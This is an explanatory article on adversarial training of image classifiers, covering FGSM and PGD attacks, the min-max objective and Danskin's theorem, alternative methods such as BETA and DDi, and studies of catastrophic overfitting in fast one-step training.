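# Strong attacks and sufficient model capacity in adversarial training

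## What is adversarial training?

Adversarial training is a way of making a machine learning model resistant to inputs that an attacker has manipulated. During training, an attack algorithm searches for small changes to each input that make the model fail, and the training procedure then adjusts the model to do better on the changed inputs. Researchers developed the method mainly on image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, and much of the evidence about it comes from them.

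An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Mądry and Kolter show a typical one in the slides of their conference tutorial, *Adversarial Robustness*. A neural network correctly classifies a photograph of a pig with 91% confidence. They then add a pattern of noise, multiplied by 0.005. The picture still looks like the same pig to a person, but the network classifies it as an airliner with 99% confidence.

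The noise is effective because it is chosen deliberately, not at random. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows why using a linear model, which multiplies each of its n input values by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose an attacker moves every input value by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The sum then shifts by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. For a small colour image of 3,072 values, with each value moved by about 3% of its range, the shift is roughly 96 times the average weight. Random noise of the same size shifts the sum far less because its contributions cancel on average. The paper argues that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear to be vulnerable in the same way.

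### The perturbation set

To defend a model, we first have to specify which changes an attacker may make to an image. These changes form the perturbation set, S. Usually, S contains all changes of at most ε to each pixel value. The resulting images form a box centred on the original image, called an ℓ∞ ball.

Most early research used two small datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains grey images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, including airplanes, frogs and trucks. The usual setting on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255, which means the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. On MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the usual setting is ε = 0.3. This is a large change, but a person can still read the digit because an MNIST pixel encodes little more than "ink" or "no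 ink". *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image uniformly grey, so that no classifier can tell them apart.

The box is a convenient choice, but it excludes many changes that leave a picture looking the same to a person, such as rotating the pig by a few degrees. A model that resists every change in one perturbation set may have no resistance to changes outside it.

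### The objective

Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make the average loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network does on an input x whose correct label is y. For classifiers it is normally the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. When the network gives "pig" a probability of 91% for the pig image, the loss is about 0.09. Once it gives "airliner" 99%, at most about 1% remains for "pig", so the loss is at least about 4.6.

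Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of adversarial training as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For one image x with label y, the inner maximisation finds the change δ in the perturbation set that gives the highest loss. E averages these worst losses over the images and labels that the model will encounter. The outer minimisation chooses the parameters that make this average as low as possible.

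Putting the maximum inside the minimum assumes that the attacker moves second, with full knowledge of θ, as the chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* in Mądry and Kolter's online tutorial explains. This assumption is pessimistic but useful, because if the worst-case loss on an input is close to zero, no change in S fools the model on that input, whatever method the attacker uses to look for one. Exact methods for finding the maximum are far too slow to run inside a training loop, so in practice training uses an attack algorithm that finds a high loss, which may not be the highest.

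### One training step

Training repeats the same short procedure many thousands of times:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels.
2. For each image x, run an attack against the model as it currently stands, and keep the perturbation δ that it finds.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters θ, at the perturbed images x + δ and with the original labels, and average it over the batch. Call the result g.
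4. Update the parameters: θ ← θ − η·g, where η is a small step size.

The loop then repeats with a new batch. The attack also has to start over, because the model has changed and the previous round's perturbations may no longer cause errors.

Step 3 treats δ as a constant, although the most damaging δ depends on θ. Danskin's theorem justifies this under certain conditions, because the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to θ then equals the gradient of the loss with δ fixed at its most damaging value. Those conditions do not strictly hold for neural networks, since the loss has kinks and attacks find only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues used this gradient anyway and saw the loss on perturbed inputs fall steadily during training.

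The tutorial chapter includes a small demonstration on MNIST with ε = 0.1. After ordinary training, a convolutional network misclassified about 71% of test images under attack. Adversarial training reduced that error rate to 2.8%. It also slightly reduced the error rate on untouched images, from about 1.1% to 0.9%, but according to the tutorial, this second improvement is specific to MNIST.

### FGSM and PGD

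Two attacks appear throughout the literature. Both use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows the direction to change each pixel slightly to raise the loss. An attacker who uses only the values and gradients of the loss is called a first-order adversary.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step of the full size:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

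The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε. This is the worst perturbation in the box for a linear model, but for a neural network it is a guess that uses the slope at the clean image to predict the loss at the edge of the box.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

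xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, and Π is the projection, which returns any point outside the perturbation set to the nearest point inside. For the box this only means clipping each pixel to the interval from x − ε to x + ε. (Mądry and colleagues print the gradient at the clean x. The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (2018), by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, have it at the current point, which is how the tutorial's code computes it.)

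Suppose one colour value in a CIFAR-10 image has a clean value of 100, with ε = 8 and α = 2, so it must stay between 92 and 108. Earlier steps have raised it to 107, where the gradient is +0.03. The gradient's sign is +1, so the next step gives 107 + 2 = 109, which the projection clips to 108. If the gradient were −0.03, the step would give 105, which needs no clipping. FGSM computes the gradient only once, at 100, and moves the value directly to 92 or 108. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 255, so a value of 250 can rise only to 255.

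Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 steps of size 2 on CIFAR-10 and 40 steps of size 0.01 on MNIST. In both cases the steps add up to more than ε, so the search can reach the edge of the box from its centre. They started each search at a random point in the box. Each attack step needs its own backward pass through the network, so training with 7 steps takes eight backward passes per image, compared with one in ordinary training.

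### Clean and robust accuracy

Researchers report two figures for a model trained in this way. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The attack has to be part of the statement, as the results of Mądry and colleagues for their two adversarially trained networks make plain:

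| Attack on the test images | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| PGD, more steps (on MNIST also 20 restarts) | 89.3% | 45.8% |

The CIFAR-10 network is the same in every row, but its robust accuracy is 56% or 46% depending on the strength of the attack. Robust accuracy can only overstate worst-case accuracy, because an image counts as safe when the attack fails on it, even though a better attack might have succeeded.

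The MNIST figures are a large gain, since an ordinarily trained network with 99.2% clean accuracy fell to 6.4% under FGSM alone. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training also improved robustness, but it reduced clean accuracy. With ordinary training, the group's wide network reached 95.2% clean accuracy, about eight points more than the robust model, and the robust model still misclassified more than half of the test images under the longer attack. Mądry and colleagues called that result "still far from satisfactory".

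### From 2013 to 2017

Work on deceiving classifiers goes back at least to 2004, and early targets included spam filters. The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine, to search for the smallest change to an image that would make a network choose a given wrong class, and they found a barely visible one for every image they tried. In one set of altered photographs, the network classified every image as "ostrich". They also trained a small MNIST network on a mix of the original training data and a pool of adversarial examples, part of which they continually replaced with new ones. Its test error on ordinary images was below 1.2%, compared with about 1.3% for the best conventional technique. Security was not yet the aim, and the search was too slow for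 wider use.

FGSM made it fast enough to generate adversarial examples during training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on a loss that gave equal weight to clean images and to FGSM versions of them, at ε = 0.25. The error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained with random noise of the same size instead, as a control, the error was still 86.2%, so the improvement came from searching for harmful perturbations rather than from adding noisy data. They also enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer, and remarked that adversarial training is clearly useful only when the model has the capacity to learn to resist adversarial examples.

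In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio repeated the FGSM step with a small step size and clipped the result each time, which is PGD without the random start. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), they applied adversarial training to ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, and replaced half of every batch with the output of a one-step attack. The trained network classified 73.9% of images correctly under that kind of attack at ε = 16/255, but only 1.5% under an iterated version of it. They also tried training on iterated attacks, which did not help, and suggested that "much larger models" might be necessary.

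Mądry and colleagues succeeded in 2017 where that attempt had failed. They trained entirely on PGD examples, and their networks resisted multi-step attacks. The two results are not directly comparable, however, because Mądry and colleagues used MNIST and CIFAR-10, which are much easier than ImageNet. *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, which claims to be the first work to apply PGD training to ImageNet, did not appear until 2018, and its training used 53 machines.

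Mądry and colleagues name two priorities for adversarial training, to "train a sufficiently high capacity network" and to "use the strongest possible adversary". Capacity is how complex a function the network can represent. They wanted more of it because a boundary that avoids a whole box around each data point is more complicated than one that only separates the points. They wanted a strong adversary because a model trained against a weak search can remain vulnerable to perturbations the search missed. Nobody can literally run the strongest possible adversary, so they used PGD from a random start, conjecturing that no other first-order adversary would do much better. In his later slides, *Machine Learning*, Mądry describes the requirement more modestly as the "ability to reliably find 'bad' perturbations".

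## Why must the training attack come close to the worst case?

During training, the attack estimates the current model's worst-case loss and supplies the perturbed image used to compute the next parameter update. A weak attack underestimates this loss, and the resulting update can move the parameters in the wrong direction.

### Lower and upper bounds

For one image x with label y, let φ(θ) be the worst-case loss, the true value of the inner maximisation. An attack returns one perturbation, δ′. Because δ′ is itself a member of S,

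L(θ, x + δ′, y) ≤ φ(θ)

The loss under attack is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and may be far below it. Suppose an attack on the pig image raises the cross-entropy only to 0.3, so the network still gives "pig" a probability of 74%. Another perturbation in the same box could still make the network give "airliner" 99%, with a loss of 4.6.

A low value of φ(θ) rules out a misclassified image in the box, and the value does not have to be close to zero. When the cross-entropy is below ln 2, about 0.69, the correct label has more than half of the probability, so the network predicts it. If the true maximum is 0.3, the network therefore classifies every image in the box correctly. Mądry and colleagues chose the min-max objective to get this guarantee, because earlier defences addressed particular attacks and gave no clear guarantee against others. The same reasoning applies to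 averages. If an allowed perturbation can make the network misclassify an image, that image has a worst-case loss of at least 0.69, so if the average worst-case loss on a test set is 0.07, at most about 10% of the images are vulnerable. An average loss of 0.07 under one particular attack does not set this limit.

The gap between the loss at the attack's perturbation δ′ and the worst-case loss is more dangerous in training than in testing, because training minimises the loss at δ′, which is only a lower bound on the worst case. A parameter update can reduce this loss by reducing the loss throughout the box. It can also reshape the loss so that the attack finds a harmless perturbation while damaging ones remain elsewhere in the box. The training loss can be equally low in both cases. Training with one-step attacks has produced the second outcome, in networks that resist the training attack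 but fail almost completely under PGD.

An alternative is to train on an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* describes a simple version. It takes the interval from x − ε to x + ε for each pixel and computes, layer by layer, limits on the value of each unit in the network. If the correct class has the highest score even for the least favourable combination of values within these limits, no perturbation of up to ε per pixel can fool the network. The limits are often loose because the calculation ignores how the units depend on each other. If two units both equal the same pixel value between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but the interval calculation allows anything from −1 to 1. According to the chapter, training on attacks gives better models in practice, both on clean images and under the best available attacks.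 Adversarial training therefore uses a lower bound, and the attack must be strong to bring that bound close to the worst case.

### Danskin's theorem

Danskin's theorem, from 1966, is what allows the training procedure to hold δ fixed when it computes the parameter update. It has three conditions. Writing L(θ, δ) for the loss on one image, they are:

- S is compact, which for a set of perturbations means closed and bounded. The ℓ∞ ball qualifies.
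- L(θ, δ) is differentiable in θ for every δ in S.
- The gradient ∇θ L(θ, δ) varies continuously with θ and δ together.

Let M(θ) be the set of all maximisers, the perturbations at which the loss equals φ(θ). For any direction h in which θ might move, the theorem gives

φ′(θ; h) = max over δ in M(θ) of h · ∇θ L(θ, δ)

The left side is the directional derivative, the rate at which the worst-case loss changes as θ starts to move in direction h. If there is only one maximiser δ*, the formula reduces to ∇φ(θ) = ∇θ L(θ, δ*). The worst-case loss and the loss with δ fixed at δ* then have the same value and slope at θ.

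Components such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, create kinks that violate the differentiability condition. Mądry and colleagues dismiss these kinks because they have measure zero, so training should practically never land exactly on one.

A more serious difficulty is that PGD may stop at a local maximum. They argue that a local maximum is the global maximum of some smaller region S′ around it, so applying the theorem to S′ gives an update that helps against an attacker confined to S′. That update makes progress against the adversarial example PGD found, but the loss over the whole of S may not fall. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) points out that a substantially suboptimal perturbation can give a misleading update, and that practitioners usually cut the search short by allowing only a small number of steps.

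### A one-parameter example

A toy loss with one parameter shows how an update goes wrong. Let L(θ, δ) = θδ, where the attacker chooses δ between −1 and 1. The worst case is |θ|, so the best parameter value is 0. The gradient with respect to θ is simply δ, and the update is θ ← θ − ηδ. Starting from θ = 0.5 with η = 0.1, the outcome depends on which δ the attack returns:

| δ | Loss at δ | θ after the update | Worst-case loss after the update |
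|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the maximiser) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Training on δ = 1 lowers the worst-case loss, but training on δ = −1 raises it. The mistake would not be visible in the training curve, because the loss at δ = −1 falls from −0.5 to −0.6. If the attack keeps returning −1, θ grows without limit while the recorded loss keeps falling.

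The attack only has to come close to the highest loss, even if δ′ is far from a particular maximiser. For positive θ, any δ that is zero or negative gives a loss of at most 0, which is at least θ below the maximum. An attack that always comes within 0.1 of the maximum must therefore return a δ with the right sign whenever |θ| is larger than 0.1, and training can bring |θ| down to about 0.1.

A similar result holds for any loss that is convex (bowl-shaped) in θ. If the attack always comes within γ of the maximum and the steps are small enough, training can get within about γ of the lowest possible worst-case loss. A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so there is no such bound for the cases of practical interest. The tutorial chapter reports only that, in practice, updates improve as the attack gets closer to the maximum.

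### When several perturbations are equally bad

At θ = 0, however, the loss is 0 for every δ, so every δ is a maximiser. An attack that returns δ = 1 has therefore solved the inner maximisation exactly. But the gradient with respect to θ is 1 at that δ, so the update moves θ to −η and raises the worst-case loss from 0 to η, for any step size η.

The example contradicts a corollary in the appendix of Mądry and colleagues, which states that the negative gradient at any maximiser, if it is not zero, is a descent direction for φ, meaning a direction in which the worst-case loss initially falls. Their proof takes the gradient g at the chosen maximiser and uses Danskin's formula to show that φ rises at a rate of at least |g|² when θ moves in direction g. They infer that φ falls when θ moves the opposite way. This is correct for a smooth function, but at a kink the slope on one side does not determine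 the slope on the other. The function |θ|, for example, rises in both directions from 0. Showing that −g is a descent direction requires putting −g into the formula, which takes the maximum over all maximisers. In the example, at θ = 0 with g = 1, this is the maximum of −δ over δ between −1 and 1, which is +1, so φ rises in direction −g as well.

*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) identified the error and gave a counterexample. The θδ example appears in *Mathematics of Data* (2023), lecture slides by Cevher, one of the paper's co-authors.

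A wrong step at θ = 0 does little harm because that value is already the best possible, but the same failure can occur where improvement is still possible. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and the attacker has only two perturbations, with losses 3a + b and −2a + b. At a = 0 and b = 1, both losses are 1, so both perturbations are maximisers. Their gradients are (3, 1) and (−2, 1). A step of size η against (3, 1) lowers 3a + b by 10η but raises −2a + b by 5η. A step against (−2, 1) lowers −2a + b by 5η but raises 3a + b by 5η. The worst-case loss therefore rises by 5η whichever perturbation the attack returns, even though reducing b alone would have lowered both losses.

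Exact ties may be rare in a real network, but near ties cause the same problem, because a training step of ordinary size can change which perturbation is the worst. Near ties also appear to be common. In the talk slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher plots perturbations that an attack found from different starting points on the same image. The perturbations are far apart, but their losses are close.

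### Combining several adversarial examples

Latorre and colleagues propose a remedy called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). It computes several adversarial examples and combines their gradients into one update that should reduce the loss at all of them. In the two-parameter example, weighting the gradients (3, 1) and (−2, 1) by 0.4 and 0.6 gives (0, 1), so a step in the opposite direction lowers only b.

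On CIFAR-10, DDi training was more stable than PGD training and raised robust accuracy faster in the early stages. These advantages were limited to networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales the values inside a network using the statistics of each batch. PGD training still did better with ReLU and batch normalisation, both common in practice, and current theory cannot explain why, according to the paper.

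A later experiment gives another reason for caution about DDi. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) applied it to a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words, accuracy was 17.8% after ordinary training, 19.9% after PGD training and 56.5% after DDi. Most of the apparent gain came from overconfidence. DDi rescales the gradient to a fixed length, which made the model almost 100% confident in nearly every answer and left the attack with little signal to follow. Ordinary training with the same rescaling but no adversarial examples reached 47.2%. Sharpening the ordinary model's output probabilities, which does not change any of its answers, was enough alone to raise its accuracy under attack to 54.4%. When Raina and colleagues undid the overconfidence, the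 robustness largely disappeared. These results concern text and do not settle whether the early gains on CIFAR-10 were real.

Cevher remarks in the lecture that the lack of a descent direction does not seem to matter in practice. The two-parameter example suggests why. Suppose training reruns the attack before each step, with η = 0.1, and the first step is against (3, 1). The worst-case loss starts at 1 and is 1.5, 1, 1, 1 and 0.5 after the next five steps. The first step raises the loss, but the five together lower it by 0.5, as much as five steps on b alone would have.

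This holds generally for losses that are convex in θ. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states the convex version of Danskin's theorem, in which the gradient at any maximiser is a subgradient of φ. A subgradient is the slope of a straight line (or plane) that touches φ at θ and never lies above it. Repeated steps against subgradients, with a suitably shrinking step size, converge to the minimum even though individual steps may increase φ. For neural networks, whose losses are not convex in θ, this is only an analogy.

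### Maximising the loss and maximising errors

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, object to the quantity that the attack maximises. A defender cares about the 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. This loss is flat except where it jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and training uses cross-entropy instead. This substitution is sound for the outer minimisation because cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is never below the 0/1 loss, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the number of errors. But the attack tries to raise that bound, and a high upper bound does not guarantee that the model makes an error.

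Cevher's slides illustrate this with four classes. The picture shows a dog, and two perturbations lead to these probabilities:

| Perturbation | Dog | Cat | Frog | Clown | Cross-entropy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | Cat (wrong) |
| B | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.35 | Dog (right) |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy selects B, which has the higher loss but does not fool the model, over A, which does fool it. With ten classes, as on CIFAR-10, the model is always right when the loss is below 0.69 and always wrong when it is above ln 10, about 2.30, but it can be either in between. With only two classes the two thresholds coincide, so this problem arises only with three or more.

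Robey and colleagues propose an alternative, the best targeted attack (BETA). For each wrong class j, BETA searches for the perturbation that maximises the margin, which is the model's score for j minus its score for the correct class. It then keeps the perturbation with the largest margin across all wrong classes. A positive margin means that the model gives a wrong answer, so if an error exists in S and the search succeeds, BETA finds one. In the dog example, the largest margin is +0.04 for A and −0.04 for B, so BETA picks A. The model still trains on the cross-entropy at the chosen perturbation. Attacker and model therefore optimise different quantities, which is why the paper's title refers to a non-zero-sum game. BETA requires a separate search for every wrong class, or nine searches per image on CIFAR-10.

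Cevher's lecture slides compare the methods on CIFAR-10. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The figure before each slash is the accuracy of the best checkpoint, and the figure after it is the accuracy at the end of training:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | PGD, 40 steps | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% / 83.2% | 45.9% / 39.5% | 44.4% / 42.6% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% / 85.3% | 45.2% / 45.0% | 44.3% / 44.1% |
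| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% / 81.7% | 49.2% / 48.7% | 45.3% / 45.3% |

At the best checkpoints, training with ten steps of BETA gives almost the same robust accuracy as PGD training, despite the extra searches. Even with 20 steps, BETA is only about one point ahead under APGD. The difference is clearer at the end of training, when the PGD-trained network has lost more than six points under the 40-step attack, a decline known as robust overfitting, and the BETA-trained networks have lost almost nothing. The size of this benefit is uncertain, because the PGD-trained network loses less than two points under APGD. APGD is meant to be the stronger attack, but it finds fewer errors on that final network than plain PGD does.

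In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora also change the attacker's loss. Their attack maximises a lower bound on the 0/1 loss instead of the usual upper bound. This lets them prove that the PGD attack converges and calculate how many iterations training needs. The result covers two-layer networks and linearly separable data, a much easier setting than CIFAR-10.

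### What remains of the argument

Neither objection justifies a weaker attack. The inequality between the loss under attack and the worst-case loss does not depend on gradients, so the error in the corollary does not affect it. BETA searches for actual errors rather than high loss, but it can still miss them if the search stops early. DDi needs several good maximisers, more than the one that ordinary adversarial training needs.

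The second half of the argument, about the update, does become weaker, because an exact maximiser no longer guarantees that the next step reduces the worst-case loss. A perturbation far from the maximum can still send the parameters in the wrong direction, as δ = −1 did at θ = 0.5. The evidence that training nevertheless works is empirical, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges.

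Even a perfect attack would not be enough, because the outcome also depends on how the model responds to it. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) studied a version of training in which the attacker and the model take turns, each making the best possible reply to the other's last move. They proved that this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier, although a robust equilibrium exists.

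The θδ example can show the same behaviour if θ, like δ, must stay between −1 and 1. When δ = 1, the model's best response is θ = −1. The attacker then switches to δ = −1, and the model moves to θ = 1. This cycle repeats, and the worst-case loss stays at 1, its highest possible value. If the model instead takes small gradient steps and the attack runs again after each one, θ moves towards 0 and then stays within one step of it.

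## What happens when the training attack is weak?

Suppose an attacker may change one input value by any δ between −1 and 1, and the model's loss is 1 + sin(πδ). Without a perturbation, the loss is 1. The slope at δ = 0 is positive, so FGSM takes the full step to δ = 1, where the loss is again 1. PGD with steps of 0.25 moves first to δ = 0.25, where the loss is about 1.71, and then to δ = 0.5, where the loss reaches its maximum of 2.

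Training on FGSM's output can produce this shape. Suppose the loss starts as the line 1 + δ. FGSM finds the true maximum, a loss of 2 at δ = 1. Training can lower that loss to 1 by flattening the line, so that the loss is 1 everywhere, or by bending it into the sine curve, which still has a loss of 2 at δ = 0.5. FGSM returns a loss of 1 in both cases, so training on its output doesn't favour the flat line. The bent curve is an example of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the gradients don't lead an attack to them. Gradient masking has made some published defences look stronger than they were.

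### Networks trained on FGSM examples

Mądry and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks, one with layers ten times as wide as the other's. They trained each network separately on clean images, FGSM examples and PGD examples, with ε = 8/255 for both attacks.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, ordinary training | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Narrow, FGSM training | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
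| Narrow, PGD training | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide, ordinary training | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM training | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD training | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Under PGD, the FGSM-trained networks get every image wrong, which is slightly worse than ordinary training. The extra width makes no difference to this.

Networks trained on FGSM examples also classify those examples more accurately than clean photographs. A competent attacker could never cause this, because leaving the image unchanged would produce more errors. Kurakin and colleagues named the effect label leaking in 2016. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about the label that the network can learn to use. Mądry and colleagues attribute the overfitting to the very restricted set of examples that FGSM produces.

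Their transfer experiments provide more direct evidence of gradient masking. The FGSM-trained wide network correctly classified 95.1% of the FGSM examples made from its own gradients, but only 53.7% of those made from a separate, ordinarily trained wide network. An attacker with full access to a network should do better than one working from a substitute, so the network's own gradients must be misleading. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) traced this kind of masking to sharp curvature of the loss close to the data. They proposed a version of FGSM that takes a small random step first, but the FGSM-trained wide network still classified 95.0% of images correctly when attacked this way.

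How much a weak training attack matters depends on ε. When ε is small, the loss is often close to linear within the box of allowed perturbations, so FGSM finds nearly the same perturbations as PGD. Mądry and colleagues consider FGSM a reasonable training attack in that case.

### The discovery of catastrophic overfitting

One-step training takes two backward passes per image, compared with eight for seven-step PGD, so researchers had good reason to try to repair it. In *Fast Is Better Than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) started FGSM from a random point in the box and obtained robust networks with a fraction of the usual computation. They also identified how one-step training fails, which is now called catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under multi-step attacks drops to almost zero, often within a single epoch (one pass through the training data), while accuracy under FGSM rises. According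 to *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026), Wong and colleagues observed that the collapse affects all data points, not just a few outliers.

In the sine example, a random start makes the failure less likely but does not remove its cause. Suppose δ starts at a random point between −1 and 1 and the attack then takes one step of size 1, clipped to the allowed range. The quarter of starts between −0.5 and 0 end between 0.5 and 1, where the loss averages about 1.64, so training includes part of the hump that FGSM from δ = 0 always misses. But the quarter of starts between 0.5 and 1 end between −0.5 and 0, where the loss is lower than with no perturbation.

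Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, identified the cause as the loss becoming strongly nonlinear inside the box. A single gradient is a good guide to the whole box only if the gradient stays roughly the same throughout it. In the sine example, the slope is π at δ = 0 and −π at δ = 1, so its direction has reversed by the end of the step. Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss when the gradients at neighbouring points in the box point in different directions.

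A similar curve appears in real networks. Teymourian and colleagues took a network that had collapsed during training at ε = 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM steps of different sizes in the same direction. Accuracy dropped sharply at a step of 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255. The shorter step did more damage because the network had reduced the loss near the points that the training attack always reached, but not between those points and the original inputs. They call this epsilon overfitting.

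### Which images set off the collapse

A nonlinear loss explains why FGSM fails, but not how training reaches that state. One explanation is a feedback loop involving perturbations that lower the loss, like those in the sine example that end between −0.5 and 0. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025), a thesis whose chapters on catastrophic overfitting first appeared as papers in 2023 and 2024, calls these abnormal adversarial examples. Training on them distorts the decision boundary further, and the distorted boundary produces more of them. In one run at ε = 16/255, training collapsed in the ninth epoch. Lin found that suppressing abnormal examples can prevent the collapse.

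Large perturbations appear to be most dangerous on images that the model classifies with low confidence. In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues divided each batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images into four groups by the model's confidence, then raised the perturbation limit to 16/255 for one group and kept it at 8/255 for the others. Training remained stable when the high-confidence images received the larger perturbations, but was prone to collapse when the low-confidence ones did, most of which were misclassified. When they divided each batch into 32 groups instead, large perturbations on a single low-confidence group of four images could be enough to trigger a collapse.

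Reducing the limit to 4/255 for the lowest-confidence group instead raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points and accuracy under PGD by 0.47 points. The proposed remedy therefore gives each image its own limit, between 4/255 and 12/255, depending on the model's confidence. These gains qualify the advice to use the strongest adversary, because a perturbation limit that suits most images can be too large for those the model has not yet learned.

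### The perturbation as a backdoor trigger

A different explanation starts from label leaking and compares the collapse with a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a pattern, or trigger, in the training data so that the model gives a chosen answer whenever the trigger appears. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that FGSM perturbations come to act as weak triggers. The network learns to recognise the label from the perturbation through a separate internal pathway, and this pathway dominates the gradients that the attack uses.

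To test whether triggers cause the collapse, the researchers kept a running average of the perturbation directions for each class and added a training penalty that pushes new perturbations away from their class average. They trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255. Random-start FGSM training ended with 0% accuracy under 50-step PGD without the penalty and 21.0% with it. This result fits the trigger explanation but does not prove it, because the penalty also restricts the network in other ways.

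As further support, one epoch of ordinary training on clean images, a standard treatment for backdoors, brought networks out of collapse, although they tended to collapse again. Zhao and colleagues also found unusually large weights in collapsed networks, and penalising these weights kept training stable in all three runs they report on CIFAR-10.

Other researchers describe the internal change differently. Lin attributes it to shortcuts that look robust under the training attack but don't make the network robust. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) measured how far a network uses features shared by several classes, and found that a collapsed network has almost completely stopped using them, though this may be a result of the collapse rather than its cause. All these descriptions are compatible with the nonlinear loss that an attacker would encounter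 from the outside.

### Weight drift

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the most detailed record of a collapse. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255. In one run, accuracy on held-out images under ten-step PGD (PGD-10) fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. A log with one entry per epoch shows only a sudden drop, so Pan repeated the training and saved the current weights and their exponential moving average every 100 batches. After each batch, the average becomes 99.95% of its old value plus 0.05% of the new weights. Across three runs, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21.

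Between the last healthy checkpoint and the next, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to 0, where 1 means identical directions. PGD-10 accuracy with the averaged weights stayed at 44–46% throughout.

Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the current ones and reran the training attack at each point. For checkpoints saved after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy lost 69–77% of its value along this line, while the training loss changed by at most 7.5% and was no lower at the collapsed end. These results show the gap between the loss under the training attack and the worst-case loss in an actual training run. Pan concludes that the weights drift in directions that barely affect the training loss, so its gradient does nothing to bring them back.

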